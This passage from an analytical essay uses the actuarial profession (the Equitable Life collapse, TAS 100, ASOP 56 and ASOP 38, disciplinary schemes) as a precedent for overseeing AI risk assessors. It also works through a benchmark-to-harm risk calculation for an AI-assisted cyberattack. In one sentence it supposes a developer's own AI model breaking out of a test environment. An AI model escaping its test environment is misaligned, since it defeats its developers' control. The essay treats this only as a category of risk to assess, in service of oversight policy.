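
2. **Tell the board.** The chief executive can't properly keep the dispute within management, because the PRA's rules require the actuary to report a major problem to the board promptly. The actuary should set out both figures, the evidence for each and the effect on capital.

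3. **Let the board decide.** If it adopts £8 million, the insurer has to deal openly with its shortage of capital, and the actuary must still consider whether that shortage is reportable. If it adopts £6 million, the actuary can't overrule it.

4. **Report to the regulator.** The actuary now has grounds to believe that the insurer may be breaching its capital requirement, which is likely to be of material significance to the PRA. That triggers the duty in the 2003 regulations. The actuary doesn't have to be certain, and section 342 protects a report made in good faith from a claim for breach of confidence. APS L2 expected the actuary to discuss the facts first with, for example, the compliance officer. Section 342 makes actuaries inform the board at the same time only where the company is a bank or investment firm, so it doesn't require that here.

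5. **Step back if necessary.** FCA rules require the actuary to be objective. An actuary who can no longer be free from bias may ask the board to reassign some duties temporarily, and should resign if that isn't enough.

6. **Explain any departure.** If the insurer dismisses the actuary, the actuary must tell the regulator without delay and describe any connected matter that the regulator ought to know about. The reserve dispute would clearly qualify.

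These protections cover reporting better than they cover the actuary's career. Section 342 stops the insurer from treating the report as a breach of duty, but it doesn't guarantee the actuary's job, and a dismissed actuary would have to rely on general employment law. The regulator might support the actuary, but it can't make other insurers want to hire someone who reported their last employer.

The chief executive's reserve figure of £6 million is just within the range that past years support. At step 4, an actuary who wanted to avoid a fight could also decide that the figure was low but defensible, and would then have no suspected breach to report.

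## Whether a paid employee can act as a watchdog: the Equitable Life case

The Chief Actuary of the invented builders' insurer could at least disagree with the chief executive. At Equitable Life, a British life insurer owned by its policyholders, Roy Ranson held both posts from 1991 to 1997. Equitable stopped selling new policies in December 2000 because it couldn't afford promises it had made decades earlier. An appointed actuary was supposed to warn the board and the regulators about such dangers, and several inquiries tried to work out why that hadn't happened.

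### Guarantees without a reserve

From 1956 to 1988 Equitable sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum income in retirement. From 1978 the guarantee was a minimum rate for converting savings into an annuity, which is an income for life. At a guaranteed annuity rate of 10%, for example, £100,000 buys £10,000 a year. Customers could keep paying in on the old terms until they retired. The Corley Committee of Inquiry (2001), which the actuarial profession set up, knew of no other British insurer whose terms were quite as generous.

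The guarantees cost nothing while market annuity rates were above the guaranteed rates, as they generally were until late 1993. Equitable put no explicit value on the guarantees in its published valuations.

Unlike other mutual insurers, Equitable kept no spare capital from past profits, on the principle that each generation of customers should get its own share of the fund and no more. This let it pay higher bonuses, which attracted customers and kept its costs per policy low, but it also left Equitable with less capital to cover losses.

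Equitable's managers believed they could use terminal bonuses in place of spare capital. A terminal bonus was part of each pension, and Equitable fixed it only when the customer retired, so they thought they could cut it to cover the cost of the guarantee. Penrose, in *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, reproduces an example that Christopher Headdon, Ranson's successor as appointed actuary, gave the directors in 1998. A customer retires with £100,000, of which £80,000 is guaranteed and £20,000 is terminal bonus. The guaranteed annuity rate is 10% and the market rate is 9%.

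- At the market rate, the customer gets £100,000 × 9% = £9,000 a year.
- If the customer insists on the guaranteed rate, Equitable cuts the bonus to £10,000, and the customer gets £90,000 × 10% = £9,000 a year.

Under this method, the guarantee added nothing unless the market rate fell below 8%. If Equitable had to pay the full bonus, the customer would get £10,000 a year. At the market rate of 9%, that income would cost £10,000 ÷ 0.09, or about £111,000, so Equitable would need an extra £11,000 for this customer.

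Equitable's managers considered the method fair because the extra £11,000 would have come from other policyholders. But the Corley Committee saw a 1985 illustration that applied both rates to the same sum, with no indication that the bonus might shrink.

### From an internal warning to closure

When market rates fell below the guaranteed rates in late 1993, Andrew Soundy, an actuary at Equitable, objected to the bonus cuts. He wrote to Ranson on 29 November that people might think the approach underhand, and suggested that customers with guarantees should bear the cost as a group. Ranson and Headdon, both senior to him, met him but kept the existing policy. Equitable also drafted a letter to explain the cuts to customers, but shelved it in 1994 when market rates recovered. The Corley Committee thought sending it might have provoked objections while there was still time to try something else.

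By 1998 market rates had fallen again and the press had taken up the issue. In September Headdon told the directors that paying full bonuses at the guaranteed rates could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He planned to reserve about £100 million, assuming that Equitable could keep cutting the bonus, and made no allowance for a court forbidding it.

In January 1999 the Government Actuary told insurers to calculate their reserves as if 90% of eligible customers would use their guarantees. Equitable offset much of the resulting liability with reinsurance, insurance that insurers buy for themselves, and claimed a credit of £809 million for it in its 1998 return to the regulator. Headdon had written a side letter recording that the contract would end if claims passed £100 million. According to the ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), Lord Penrose's inquiry found that the regulator would not have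 accepted the reinsurance at that value if it had known about the letter.

On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the bonus cuts were unlawful. It also barred Equitable from giving lower bonuses to customers with guarantees as a group, which was apparently what Soundy had proposed. His remedy might therefore have failed in court too, although it would probably have brought the dispute to a head years earlier. The official summary of *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) puts the resulting liability at £1.5 billion. Equitable failed to find a buyer and closed to new business on 8 December 2000. In July 2001 it cut the value of its customers' policies.

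### What the board and the regulators knew

Ranson became appointed actuary in 1982, a director in 1985 and chief executive in 1991, and retired in 1997, according to The Independent's *Penrose report 'deeply flawed', blasts former Equitable chief*. Penrose's findings, as quoted in Hansard, include three things that he did not tell the board:

- decisions that managers took between 1983 and 1993 about recovering the cost of the guarantees from terminal bonuses;
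- the risks that these practices created for customers who had no guarantee;
- the business risks in the way he managed Equitable's finances generally.

The board formally approved the bonus cuts at the end of 1993, but Penrose thought its understanding of the guarantees was "at best limited" until autumn 1997. The non-executive directors depended so heavily on Ranson for actuarial advice that they had almost no influence over that side of the business.

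The regulators depended on him too. Under the rules of the time, the appointed actuary had the main responsibility for protecting what the law called policyholders' reasonable expectations. Officials read the annual returns and reacted to what they found. Penrose described the returns as opaque and Ranson as obstructive when officials asked questions.

The Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, who investigates complaints about public bodies, examined how the regulators handled the same events. A news release on her report, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008), calls the appointed actuary a "whistle-blower" with a central place in the system. The regulators let one man serve as both appointed actuary and chief executive for more than six years, and so lost the ability to rely on him, because reporting the company to them would have meant reporting himself.

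Abraham and Penrose differ on how much Equitable hid. Penrose found that Equitable's references to the guarantees did not properly disclose their nature and extent. Abraham found that Equitable had fully disclosed both in earlier returns, and that officials noticed the bonus policy but didn't consider its implications. If Abraham is right, part of the problem was that regulators didn't act on information they already had, and a more candid actuary might have achieved less than Penrose's account suggests.

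### Where the inquiries put the blame

The Corley Committee of Inquiry found no evidence that any appointed actuary at Equitable had ignored the profession's guidance. This does little to clear them, because the committee could not compel evidence, relied substantially on Equitable's own account of the sequence of events, and did not know what advice the actuaries had given the board. Its clearest conclusion was that it was hard to see how an appointed actuary could do the job as intended while also being chief executive.

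Penrose, with a much wider remit, concluded that Equitable was principally "the author of its own misfortunes". He considered regulatory failures secondary, and blamed them less on officials than on the light-touch system they ran, which ministers and Parliament had chosen. He declined to judge whether Ranson had breached his duties, leaving that to the courts and the profession.

The Ombudsman took almost the opposite view of the regulators. She said that Parliament had given them robust powers that they failed to use, and she made ten findings of maladministration. For example, she criticised officials for knowingly allowing Ranson to keep both posts.

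This disagreement matters to anyone copying the office of appointed actuary. Better rules might prevent a repeat if the system was at fault, but if the officials were at fault, even good rules would depend on a regulator with the staff and the will to question what the actuary sends it. Equitable seems to have had both problems, since no rule separated the two posts and the regulators didn't make up for the lack of one.

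### Whether the court ruling caused the collapse

*Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions* reports that around 800,000 people lost money. It also reports that Headdon insisted the House of Lords ruling had caused the crisis and called the Penrose report unbalanced. Ranson attacked the report and its methods in a statement to The Independent.

Headdon's argument has some merit. Equitable had legal advice that its directors could vary the bonus, and the regulators appeared to accept the practice. The Corley Committee thought Equitable might have been able to handle its situation until the ruling forced it to seek a buyer. It also doubted that any appointed actuary could have changed the board's mind once the lawyers had supported it.

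Penrose accepted that the ruling triggered the crisis but not that it was the only cause. The £1.5 billion claim was less than 5% of Equitable's £32 billion in funds. He calculated that excessive bonuses had already cost the fund £1.8 billion by the end of 2000, which was more than the claim. Customers whose policies matured had taken out more than their fair share. Equitable's later management disputed the connection between the bonuses and the cuts of 2001, and Penrose left that argument to the courts.

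His explanation is still the more convincing, because Headdon's own figures showed how much depended on the case. Suppose Equitable's lawyers had put the chance of losing at only 10% (an invented figure). The average cost would be 10% of £1.5 billion, or £150 million, more than the planned reserve. The average also understates the problem, since losing would threaten the whole company. An actuary could reasonably have expected Equitable to win and still have warned customers what would happen if it lost. Customers got no such warning until it was too late, and the Ombudsman criticised the regulators for not making sure that Equitable had a proper basis for its silence.

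### Which failures came from the office and which from the man

The dual role can't explain everything that went wrong. The decisions that Ranson kept from the board began in 1983, eight years before he became chief executive, and Headdon wrote the side letter after Equitable had separated the posts. Separation would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the same people had worked together for years and believed in the same bonus policy.

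Some of the failures came from the design of the office. For example, the board and the regulators both got their actuarial information from one person. Soundy saw the danger in 1993, but the statutory whistle-blowing role belonged to Ranson, who had just turned him down. A frontier developer with one appointed AI risk assessor could have the same problem if a junior researcher noticed a danger but the regulator heard only from the assessor.

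The appointed actuary also had to check a policy that he had helped to create. He recommended the bonuses, then judged whether the company could afford them and whether they were fair. Even an honest person does this badly, because the assumptions that made the policy look sensible will also make it pass the check. The Corley Committee thought the legal advice might have persuaded the actuary himself, in which case he would have seen nothing to report. An AI risk assessor who had helped to design a developer's safeguards would be in a similar position.

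If Penrose's account is right, Ranson's withholding of information from directors and obstruction of regulators were personal failures that his office did not require. Other insurers had appointed actuaries under the same law and also sold guaranteed annuities, but did not fail in this way. This comparison makes the office look slightly better than it should, because most of those insurers had fewer guarantees relative to their size and more spare capital. Their actuaries may have been no more candid than Ranson but had more room for error.

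Ranson's salary was only part of his conflict of interest. He also had power over the company, was responsible for the policy under review and controlled what others heard about it. An outside consultant would have lacked most of that power but would still have depended on Equitable for fees.

### The British reforms

The reforms addressed several of these weaknesses. The Corley Committee recommended that an actuary should resist holding both posts, and current rules require insurers to take reasonable steps to keep them apart. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, moved key decisions about investments and bonuses in with-profits funds from the appointed actuary to the board, leaving the actuary to advise on them. The regulator also began requiring life insurers to reserve for terminal bonuses, which made it harder to treat them as a free source of money.

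From December 2004, a life insurer's auditors had to take advice from a Reviewing Actuary, an independent actuary who examines the work of the insurer's own actuaries. The Corley Committee had already considered whether outside review would have saved Equitable. It thought a colleague would probably have found nothing unreasonable, while an outsider might have asked why Equitable's methods differed from its competitors'. It concluded only that outside review "could possibly" have made a difference. The outsider might have accepted Equitable's answers, as the auditors and regulators apparently did.

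After Penrose reported, the government asked Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession, and he found that the problems extended beyond Equitable. The *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (Morris, 2005) criticised actuaries for being insular and for putting too little emphasis on how uncertain long-term estimates are. The profession's standards were weak or ambiguous, and people suspected that commercial interests had influenced them. The profession also did not actively check whether its members followed the standards. Many clients admitted that they trusted their actuary instead of scrutinising the advice, much as Equitable's non-executives had.

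Morris therefore recommended that the Financial Reporting Council oversee the profession and set its technical standards through a new board. He rejected a dedicated statutory regulator as too costly for a profession with only 4,500 fully qualified practising members in Britain. A dedicated regulator would be much harder to justify for a few dozen AI risk assessors, who would probably need to share an existing one.

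He also recorded concern about the roles reserved by law for actuaries. He kept these roles in life insurance and pensions for the time being, because actuaries had a unique advantage in valuing long-term liabilities, but he saw no reason for a permanent monopoly if others acquired the skill. For general insurance, he suggested that regulators consult on requiring advice from an approved person with relevant skills, who need not be an actuary. This suggestion is a useful precedent for AI, where no existing profession has a comparable advantage.

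Morris published his report in March 2005, three months after the new life insurance regime began, so it couldn't show whether the reforms worked. The absence of another case like Equitable would be weak evidence that they did, because Britain also changed its accounting rules, capital requirements and regulators over the same years, and any of those changes could explain it.

### Evidence from New Zealand

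New Zealand, where a 2010 Act requires every licensed insurer to have an appointed actuary, offers more direct evidence of how the role works day to day. In 2020 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the central bank and insurance supervisor, published its *Thematic review of the appointed actuary role*. The review covered 15 of the country's 87 licensed insurers, some of which employed their appointed actuary and some of which used a consultant.

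The Bank judged the regime "largely effective". The actuaries kept their knowledge up to date, many had other actuaries regularly review their most important work, and insurers valued their reports highly. Insurers' approval is not strong evidence of independence, though, since Equitable's directors also relied heavily on their actuary. The Bank's two main findings were that senior managers' influence and reporting lines could compromise the actuary's impartiality, and that the Bank needed to explain its expectations more clearly. The law firm Chapman Tripp's *RBNZ thematic review of Appointed Actuaries* (2020) adds that the Bank saw the role as far wider than insurers had realised.

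In response, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank releases thematic review of Appointed Actuary role* (2020) promised regular one-to-one meetings between the Bank and the actuaries of certain designated insurers, without managers or directors present, and an exit interview for every departing actuary. Routine meetings have an advantage over a duty to report because an actuary can mention an early doubt without accusing anyone. They would also have let British officials question Ranson directly, although he was already obstructive and might have told them little.

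The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Insurance (Prudential Supervision) Amendment Bill* (2026) consults on a draft law, expected to take effect in late 2028, that would require locally incorporated insurers to get the Bank's approval before appointing an actuary. Britain already requires approval. The New Zealand Society of Actuaries opposes the change in its response, also titled *Insurance (Prudential Supervision) Amendment Bill* (2026). It would prefer insurers to choose and the Bank to have 20 working days to object. It also argues that the Bank should take doubts about an actuary's competence or conduct to the profession's disciplinary process. But that process deals mainly with what an actuary has already done, whereas a regulator can refuse an unsuitable combination of posts before any harm occurs.

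The Society also wants to narrow the proposed duty to report breaches. Under its version, an actuary would have to report a material breach only if the insurer had not reported it fairly and was unlikely to do so. It warns that under a broader duty, actuaries may ask for less information, or managers may leave them out of discussions. That risk is real, and Australia has seen signs of a related problem. Money Management's *APRA moves on life/risk actuarial scrutiny* says the Australian regulator worried that the role had become too focused on compliance, and reported higher turnover among life insurers' appointed actuaries and difficulty recruiting them. But the Society's version depends on the actuary being independent enough to judge the insurer's intentions. Ranson could not have been, because he ran Equitable while serving as its appointed actuary between 1991 and 1997.

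The New Zealand Society of Actuaries asks that smaller insurers be allowed to have one person as both appointed actuary and chief risk officer, provided they manage the conflict. This combination is milder than Ranson's, since a risk officer does not run the company. Actuaries Digital's *The Appointed Actuary Role* explains that Australia still forbids it because the risk officer is supposed to challenge the actuary's work. The Society argues that a small insurer may struggle to fill a separate post, but that would hardly apply to a frontier developer large enough to face SB 53's heaviest duties.

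## Professional standards for models

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) now sets technical standards for British actuaries, as Morris recommended after Equitable Life closed to new business. Its current general standard, *TAS 100* (2023), binds every IFoA member who does technical actuarial work within the standard's geographic scope.

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board issues Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs). *ASOP No. 56* has covered models of all kinds since October 2020. *ASOP No. 38* (2021) adds duties for catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters to estimate losses when there are too few past claims to rely on.

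These standards govern how an actuary chooses, tests and describes a model. None prescribes a formula or a maximum error. TAS 100 has seven mandatory principles, with more detailed expectations attached. An actuary can depart from an expectation, but must justify any material departure by showing how the work still met the principle. British actuaries must also state in any material report that the work complies with TAS 100, and give the user the evidence on request. The American standards require an actuary to disclose material departures from them.

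### What the signer has to do

Suppose the Chief Actuary of the builders' insurer is about to sign for the £8 million reserve. The actuary must first check that the model fits its purpose. ASOP 56 defines that purpose as the goal or question the model addresses. The actuary considers the model's level of detail, the dependencies it recognises and whether it shows how far results could vary around the average. A method that estimates the average reserve well may be useless for estimating the capital the insurer needs to survive a bad year.

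TAS 100 requires data to be "sufficiently accurate, complete and appropriate" and requires the actuary to identify any material bias. Missing or over-represented extreme events are one warning sign. If the insurer's records omit a building collapse that took twelve years to settle, the 20% average will be too high and the reserve too low.

Under ASOP 56, an actuary setting assumptions looks to the insurer's own experience, then to other relevant experience such as the industry's, and to expectations about the future. The actuary must also check the assumptions together, because small errors in the same direction compound. If a model multiplies five factors and each is 20% too low, the result is 0.8⁵, or about a third of what it should be. TAS 100 directs actuaries to look for adjustments that "reflect a desired outcome", as the chief executive's case for £6 million does. If there is too little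 information to set an assumption reliably, the actuary should consider the range of outcomes that alternative assumptions would produce.

The actuary then tests the model, for example by checking its formulas and reconciling its inputs with their sources. ASOP 56 separately requires the actuary to validate the model by establishing that its output reasonably represents what is being modelled. The actuary might compare the output with past results, with data held back while building the model, or with another model. All of these methods are optional, so a model with no history to compare against doesn't automatically fail. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024), which is persuasive but not binding, adds that validators are least likely to be biased if they are independent of the developers.

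An actuary who uses somebody else's model remains responsible for whether it is fit for purpose. But the FRC makes an exception for "indirect" use, where a colleague runs a model and hands over only the result. The actuary must then ensure that the result is appropriate as data or as an assumption, but is not responsible for whether the colleague's model complies. This is a sensible way to divide work in an insurer, but it could be a weakness in AI risk assessment. The most doubtful step might happen inside the model of an evaluator who belongs to no profession, and the assessor would receive only a number.

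Limitations are known problems with a model, rather than things that might go wrong. The actuary must disclose material limitations and work out what they imply. The FRC lists possible responses, from recalibrating the model to restricting its use or abandoning it.

Finally, the actuary has to explain the result to the people who will use it. Under TAS 100, the report should define terms such as "best estimate", show how sensitive the result is to material judgements, and explain any material change since the last exercise. The actuary must leave out immaterial information if it obscures what matters, and must correct any misunderstanding they become aware of. They must also document the work well enough for a technically competent reviewer to assess the judgements. ASOP 56 is weaker on documentation, because it only requires the actuary to "consider" preparing it.

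### Models from outside the actuary's field

Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 convinced many American actuaries that their traditional methods were severely inadequate for such events. They turned to computer simulations built by other specialists, which they couldn't fully check. In response to concern about this, the Actuarial Standards Board issued *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38*, "Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise" (2000). The Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015) likewise tells Australian actuaries that most of them are not experts in catastrophe modelling and will usually need to rely on others.

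The 2021 revision of ASOP 38 covers any model of rare events with severe or widespread effects, including terrorist acts and pandemics. An actuary who uses one should consider:

- whether the people who built it are experts in the relevant field;
- how far other experts have reviewed or validated it, and where they are known to disagree in ways that matter to the result;
- whether any industry or regulatory standards apply to it, and whether anyone has certified that it meets them.

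The actuary may rely on experts even to answer these questions, but should disclose the extent of that reliance. An actuary with no knowledge of seismology can therefore ask one seismologist whether another's model is sound. Seismology is a recognised field with journals, rival models and earthquakes to check the models against, which makes this reliance less circular.

Even when an actuary delegates some of the work, ASOP 38 requires them to have a basic understanding of the model's components and how they interrelate. The actuary should identify the fields of expertise behind the model and make a reasonable effort to find out whether it follows generally accepted practice in them. Historical data must adequately represent the range of outcomes that are reasonable to expect given current knowledge. A long record of past storms could fail this test if the climate has changed.

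An actuary who uses a catastrophe model should also follow ASOP 56. Under that standard, an actuary relying on experts "may" consider the more basic question of whether the underlying science "is likely to produce useful models for the intended purpose", but is not obliged to. The answer is fairly obvious for hurricanes, but this might be the most important question in an AI risk assessment, and a standard for AI risk assessors should probably require them to consider it.

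ASOP 38 might not apply to some AI risks, because it excludes models of operational risks. Many risk managers would see a developer's own AI model breaking out of a test environment as an operational risk, but not a criminal's use of the same AI model against a hospital.

### Who enforces the standards

The FRC writes TAS 100, but the IFoA is responsible for enforcing it (IFoA 2022). The IFoA never wanted the FRC to have a general standard, and suggested that it write standards only for specific areas of work. The IFoA also opposed the proposed principle on risk identification, arguing that "There is nothing inherently actuarial in risk identification." The FRC adopted it anyway, as Principle 1. The IFoA's objection counts against the idea that actuaries are natural AI risk assessors, since an assessor must first work out how an AI model could cause harm.

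The IFoA monitors actuarial work mainly by reviewing whole areas of practice. It published its ninth such review, on cyber risk, in December 2024. For a 2025 review of advice on pension scheme design, participating organisations supplied their own examples and are unlikely to have sent their worst. The reviews can spread good practice, but they are a poor way to catch an individual actuary who has signed off a bad model.

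The disciplinary scheme deals with misconduct by individuals. It usually depends on a complaint, although the IFoA can start a case itself. A panel of two reviews the recommendation on whether to investigate. If the case goes ahead, a member of staff gathers the facts and a larger panel decides whether they point to misconduct. Contested or serious cases can go to a tribunal, which has the power to expel members. If the FRC takes over a case, the IFoA stops its own. Misconduct means falling significantly short of the behaviour, integrity, competence or judgement that others might reasonably expect, so an estimate that turns out wrong isn't misconduct in itself.

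The IFoA's *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025* lists 13 complaints, down from 23 the year before, and eight that the IFoA accepted for investigation. The IFoA has over 34,000 members, so that is about one complaint for every 2,600. Most of the accepted cases concerned matters such as exam cheating, falsified documents, a criminal conviction or a breach of confidentiality. The technical cases all involved pensions on divorce, where an actuary helps a separating couple divide their pensions. One former member received a reprimand and a £2,000 fine for errors in a report and for failing to take responsibility for them. None of the listed cases concerned an insurer's reserves or a catastrophe model.

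Actuaries may rarely build bad models, but the disciplinary figures are limited evidence of this. Simpson and Heath (2025), in *Annual Report of the Disciplinary Committee*, note that there are too few cases to establish trends, and any cases that the FRC handled itself would not appear in the figures. Complaints also depend on people seeing the work. A divorcing spouse reads the actuary's report, loses money if it is wrong and has good reason to complain, while very few people outside an insurer see the workings behind its reserve. An AI risk assessment would be closer to the reserve, because the public would bear the harm while the developer kept most of the evidence. A disciplinary scheme for AI risk assessors would therefore need someone to inspect their work routinely.

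### AI as a tool in actuarial work

The FRC commissioned the Government Actuary's Department to find out how British actuaries were using AI. Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson (2023), in *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, surveyed 104 people and interviewed 37 in the first half of 2023. Average use was 2.1 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extensively"), even though the survey targeted people who used AI. Most organisations had not changed their formal governance, and few actuaries had the skills to review AI work. Participants worried about "black box" models and about colleagues who relied too heavily on the results. No one mentioned ChatGPT in the survey, but it came up in almost every interview, so the usage figures were probably out of date by the time they were published.

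The FRC then confirmed in October 2024 that its duties on models apply to AI models in actuarial work. An actuary who still can't understand an AI model after trying to analyse it may be unable to comply with TAS 100. In one of the FRC's worked examples, an actuary compares five pricing models for motor insurance and recommends the one that ranks fourth for accuracy, because the committee that must approve it can understand how it works. In another, an actuary wants to replace the chain ladder, the method behind the builders' reserve, with a neural network. The actuary gets one reviewer who knows reserving and another who knows machine learning. If the network will update itself in use, the actuary also sets limits on acceptable output and decides in advance when to stop the updates.

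The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) similarly places AI models under existing model governance, but warns that self-adapting systems and outside suppliers can make it unclear who is responsible for the outcome. The framework is educational and not binding. The Association was also considering changes to its model standard on general practice, which national bodies can adopt. In Britain, the FRC's *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)* page lists one new text from 2026, on pensions legislation.

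The duty to understand a model would require AI risk assessors to understand the risk model, which is a narrower task than understanding the AI model whose effects it estimates. Actuaries can price hurricane cover without being able to predict individual storms. An assessor could similarly treat an AI model as a black box, provided good evidence linked its test results to what happens when people use it.

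### From a benchmark score to a probability of harm

In the earlier invented example, 200 groups a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, and a new AI model raises their success rate from 1% to 4%. Suppose the 4% comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The AI model solves 60% of 200 tasks, and a panel of experts judges that this score corresponds to a 4% success rate in real attacks. The experts also think one successful attack in 1,000 would cause more than $1 billion of damage, the financial threshold in SB 53. The risk model then gives 200 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.008 such attacks a year, or a probability of about 0.8%.

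An assessor could probably meet the duty concerning purpose today if the question is narrow, such as "What is the chance that attackers using this AI model cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident next year?" rather than "How dangerous is this AI model?" The assessor would also have to separate the AI model's contribution from what would have happened anyway. At the old success rate the risk was 0.2%, so the AI model adds about 0.6 percentage points.

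The data would partly meet the standards. Other testers could rerun the benchmark, and a score of 60% on 200 tasks has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. But tasks that a computer can mark may not resemble an attack on a real company, whose staff would try to stop it. Evidence about attackers would be much worse, since many victims don't report attacks and very large losses are rare.

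The standards allow assumptions based on judgement if the assessor justifies them and considers credible alternatives. Suppose some experts put the success rate at 2% and others at 8%, and their estimates of the share of attacks that exceed $1 billion range from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The annual probability then ranges from 0.04% to about 15%. An assessor who reports and explains that range has met the duty on assumptions, but the range would be of little use to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

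The attempt fails at validation. The assessor can check the arithmetic, vary the inputs and compare the result with other risk models, but if those models use the same benchmark and experts, their agreement is weak evidence. Nobody could check the 0.8% against experience, because even a correct estimate implies an average wait of 125 years for one event. The intermediate steps of the calculation are easier to validate. The risk model predicts eight successful attacks of any size next year, and someone with good incident records could compare that with the actual number. An assessor could also fit the link between scores and attacks using data from older AI models, then test whether it predicts what attackers achieve with newer ones.

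The assessor could easily disclose reliance on other experts but would struggle to answer the questions in ASOP 38. There are recognised experts in cybersecurity, but hardly any in converting benchmark scores into attack rates. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art, so the assessor has no generally accepted practice to compare the work with. The assessor can report the disagreement, but has no established field to consult about who is right.

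Stating limitations is much easier. The assessor can write that the risk model omits attacks that no human group decided to start, and that a stronger AI model would make the 4% figure obsolete. Communication is also achievable, but it depends on whom the assessor names as the report's user. Under TAS 100, the evidence of compliance goes to the "intended user". If that is only the developer's board, the regulator may need another legal route to obtain the workings.

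### Good process and accurate estimates

An actuary can follow all of these rules and still be badly wrong. An appendix to ASOP 56 states that even careful modelling doesn't eliminate uncertainty, and that actual results may differ significantly from a model's output. Compliance shows only that the actuary took certain steps and documented them well enough for someone else to question.

This is hard to reconcile with TAS 100's stated aim of letting users place "a high degree of reliance" on actuarial information. A critic could object that a compliance statement next to the 0.8% would make it look more trustworthy than the same figure in a blog post, even though the evidence behind both is identical. The developer's executives would quote the 0.8% and forget the range. This worry is serious because Morris found that many clients trusted their actuary instead of scrutinising the advice.

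Defenders of the standards can reply that a compliant report could not give the 0.8% alone. It would also have to explain the range, the thin evidence and the judgements that most affect the result. An assessor who couldn't validate the risk model for its purpose shouldn't claim compliance. The law also requires developers to assess these risks whether or not a standard exists, and without a standard they can choose a convenient number and show little of how they reached it.

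The reply is right about what the rules require, but it depends on professionals refusing to sign when the evidence is too weak. The disciplinary figures are little reassurance, because none of the listed cases involved an actuary who signed off on a catastrophe estimate without enough support. A cautious standard for AI would let assessors sign off on the test results, the arithmetic and the predicted number of smaller attacks, but forbid them to attach a compliance statement to the final probability until they had a way to validate it. Regulators would get less than Measure 3.4 of the EU's Code seems to call for, but they would know which parts of the estimate a professional was prepared to defend.

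## How actuaries estimate catastrophes with little or no loss history

The 0.8% in the cyberattack example came from multiplying a number of attacks by the chance that each one is disastrous. Actuaries use a similar method for hurricanes and terrorist attacks, estimating separately how often they happen and how much each one costs. They can get both numbers from their own records for ordinary claims, but their records of catastrophes are short or empty, so they need other sources.

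### How often and how much

The usual starting point is this formula for a year's losses:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

S is the total loss, N is the number of events in the year, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the costs of the individual events. N and the costs are random. In the compound Poisson model, events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The probability of exactly n events in a year is then e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!, where e is about 2.718 and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The model also assumes the cost of an event doesn't depend on how many events there are.

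Suppose severe storms strike an insurer's region once every five years on average, so λ = 0.2. Nine storms in ten cost the insurer £10 million, and the tenth costs £100 million. (These figures are invented.)

- The average storm costs 0.9 × £10 million + 0.1 × £100 million = £19 million.
- The average yearly loss is 0.2 × £19 million = £3.8 million.
- The chance of a year with no storm is e^(−0.2), or 82%.
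- The chance of a year with at least one £100 million storm is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2%.

The rare large storms account for £2 million of the £3.8 million. But the insurer has an 82% chance of going a decade without one, and in that case its records would show an average loss of only about £1.8 million a year. An actuary who relied on ten years of the insurer's own records would therefore probably set the price too low.

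In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss using this model to think about frontier AI. They point out that even the model's simplest form needs a distribution of loss sizes, which nobody can supply without some idea of what could go wrong.

### How much weight a short record deserves

Actuaries call the weight they give to their own data its credibility, written Z:

Estimate = Z × own data + (1 − Z) × other information

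The other information might be the industry average or last year's rate. Mahler and Dean (2001) explain the classical way to choose Z in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter that the Society of Actuaries has used as examination reading. The data get full weight (Z = 1) if the number of claims is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to move it far from its true average. A common standard requires a 90% probability that the number is within 5% of that average.

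In the Poisson model, a count with an average of n has a standard deviation of √n, so the typical fluctuation is 1/√n of the average. About 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The standard therefore requires 1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05, which gives n = 1,082 claims.

With fewer claims, Z is √(n ÷ 1,082). An insurer that has seen three severe storms has a Z of √(3 ÷ 1,082), or about 5%. If the three storms came in ten years, its own rate is 0.3 storms a year. If the rate estimated from the longer regional record is 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.11.

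The choice of standard matters a lot here. Mahler and Dean concede that it involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments", and that someone may have made the choice decades ago. Their loosest standard, an 80% chance of being within 30%, needs only 18 claims. Three storms would then get a weight of 41%, and the estimate would rise to 0.18. (The calculation is also rough for such small counts, because it assumes enough claims for a bell curve.)

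Estimating total cost takes even more data than estimating frequency because the size of events also varies. In the invented storm example, the number of storms needed rises from 1,082 to about 3,270. At one storm every five years, the insurer would need more than 16,000 years of records.

The classical formula also doesn't account for the quality of the other information, which gets the remaining 95% of the weight whether it is a century of regional weather records or a guess.

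### What a clean record shows

An insurer with no events gets Z = 0 if it puts its observed count into the formula, which gives its clean record no weight. But a clean record does limit how high the event rate could plausibly be. In a Poisson model with a rate of λ events a year, the probability of no events in T years is e^(−λT). With a 5% cut-off, rates that make this probability less than 0.05 are ruled out. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one for which e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ T.

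| Years without an event | Highest plausible rate (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 a year, or three events every four years |
| 30 | 0.1 a year, or one in 10 years |
| 100 | 0.03 a year, or one in 33 years |
| 600 | 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years |

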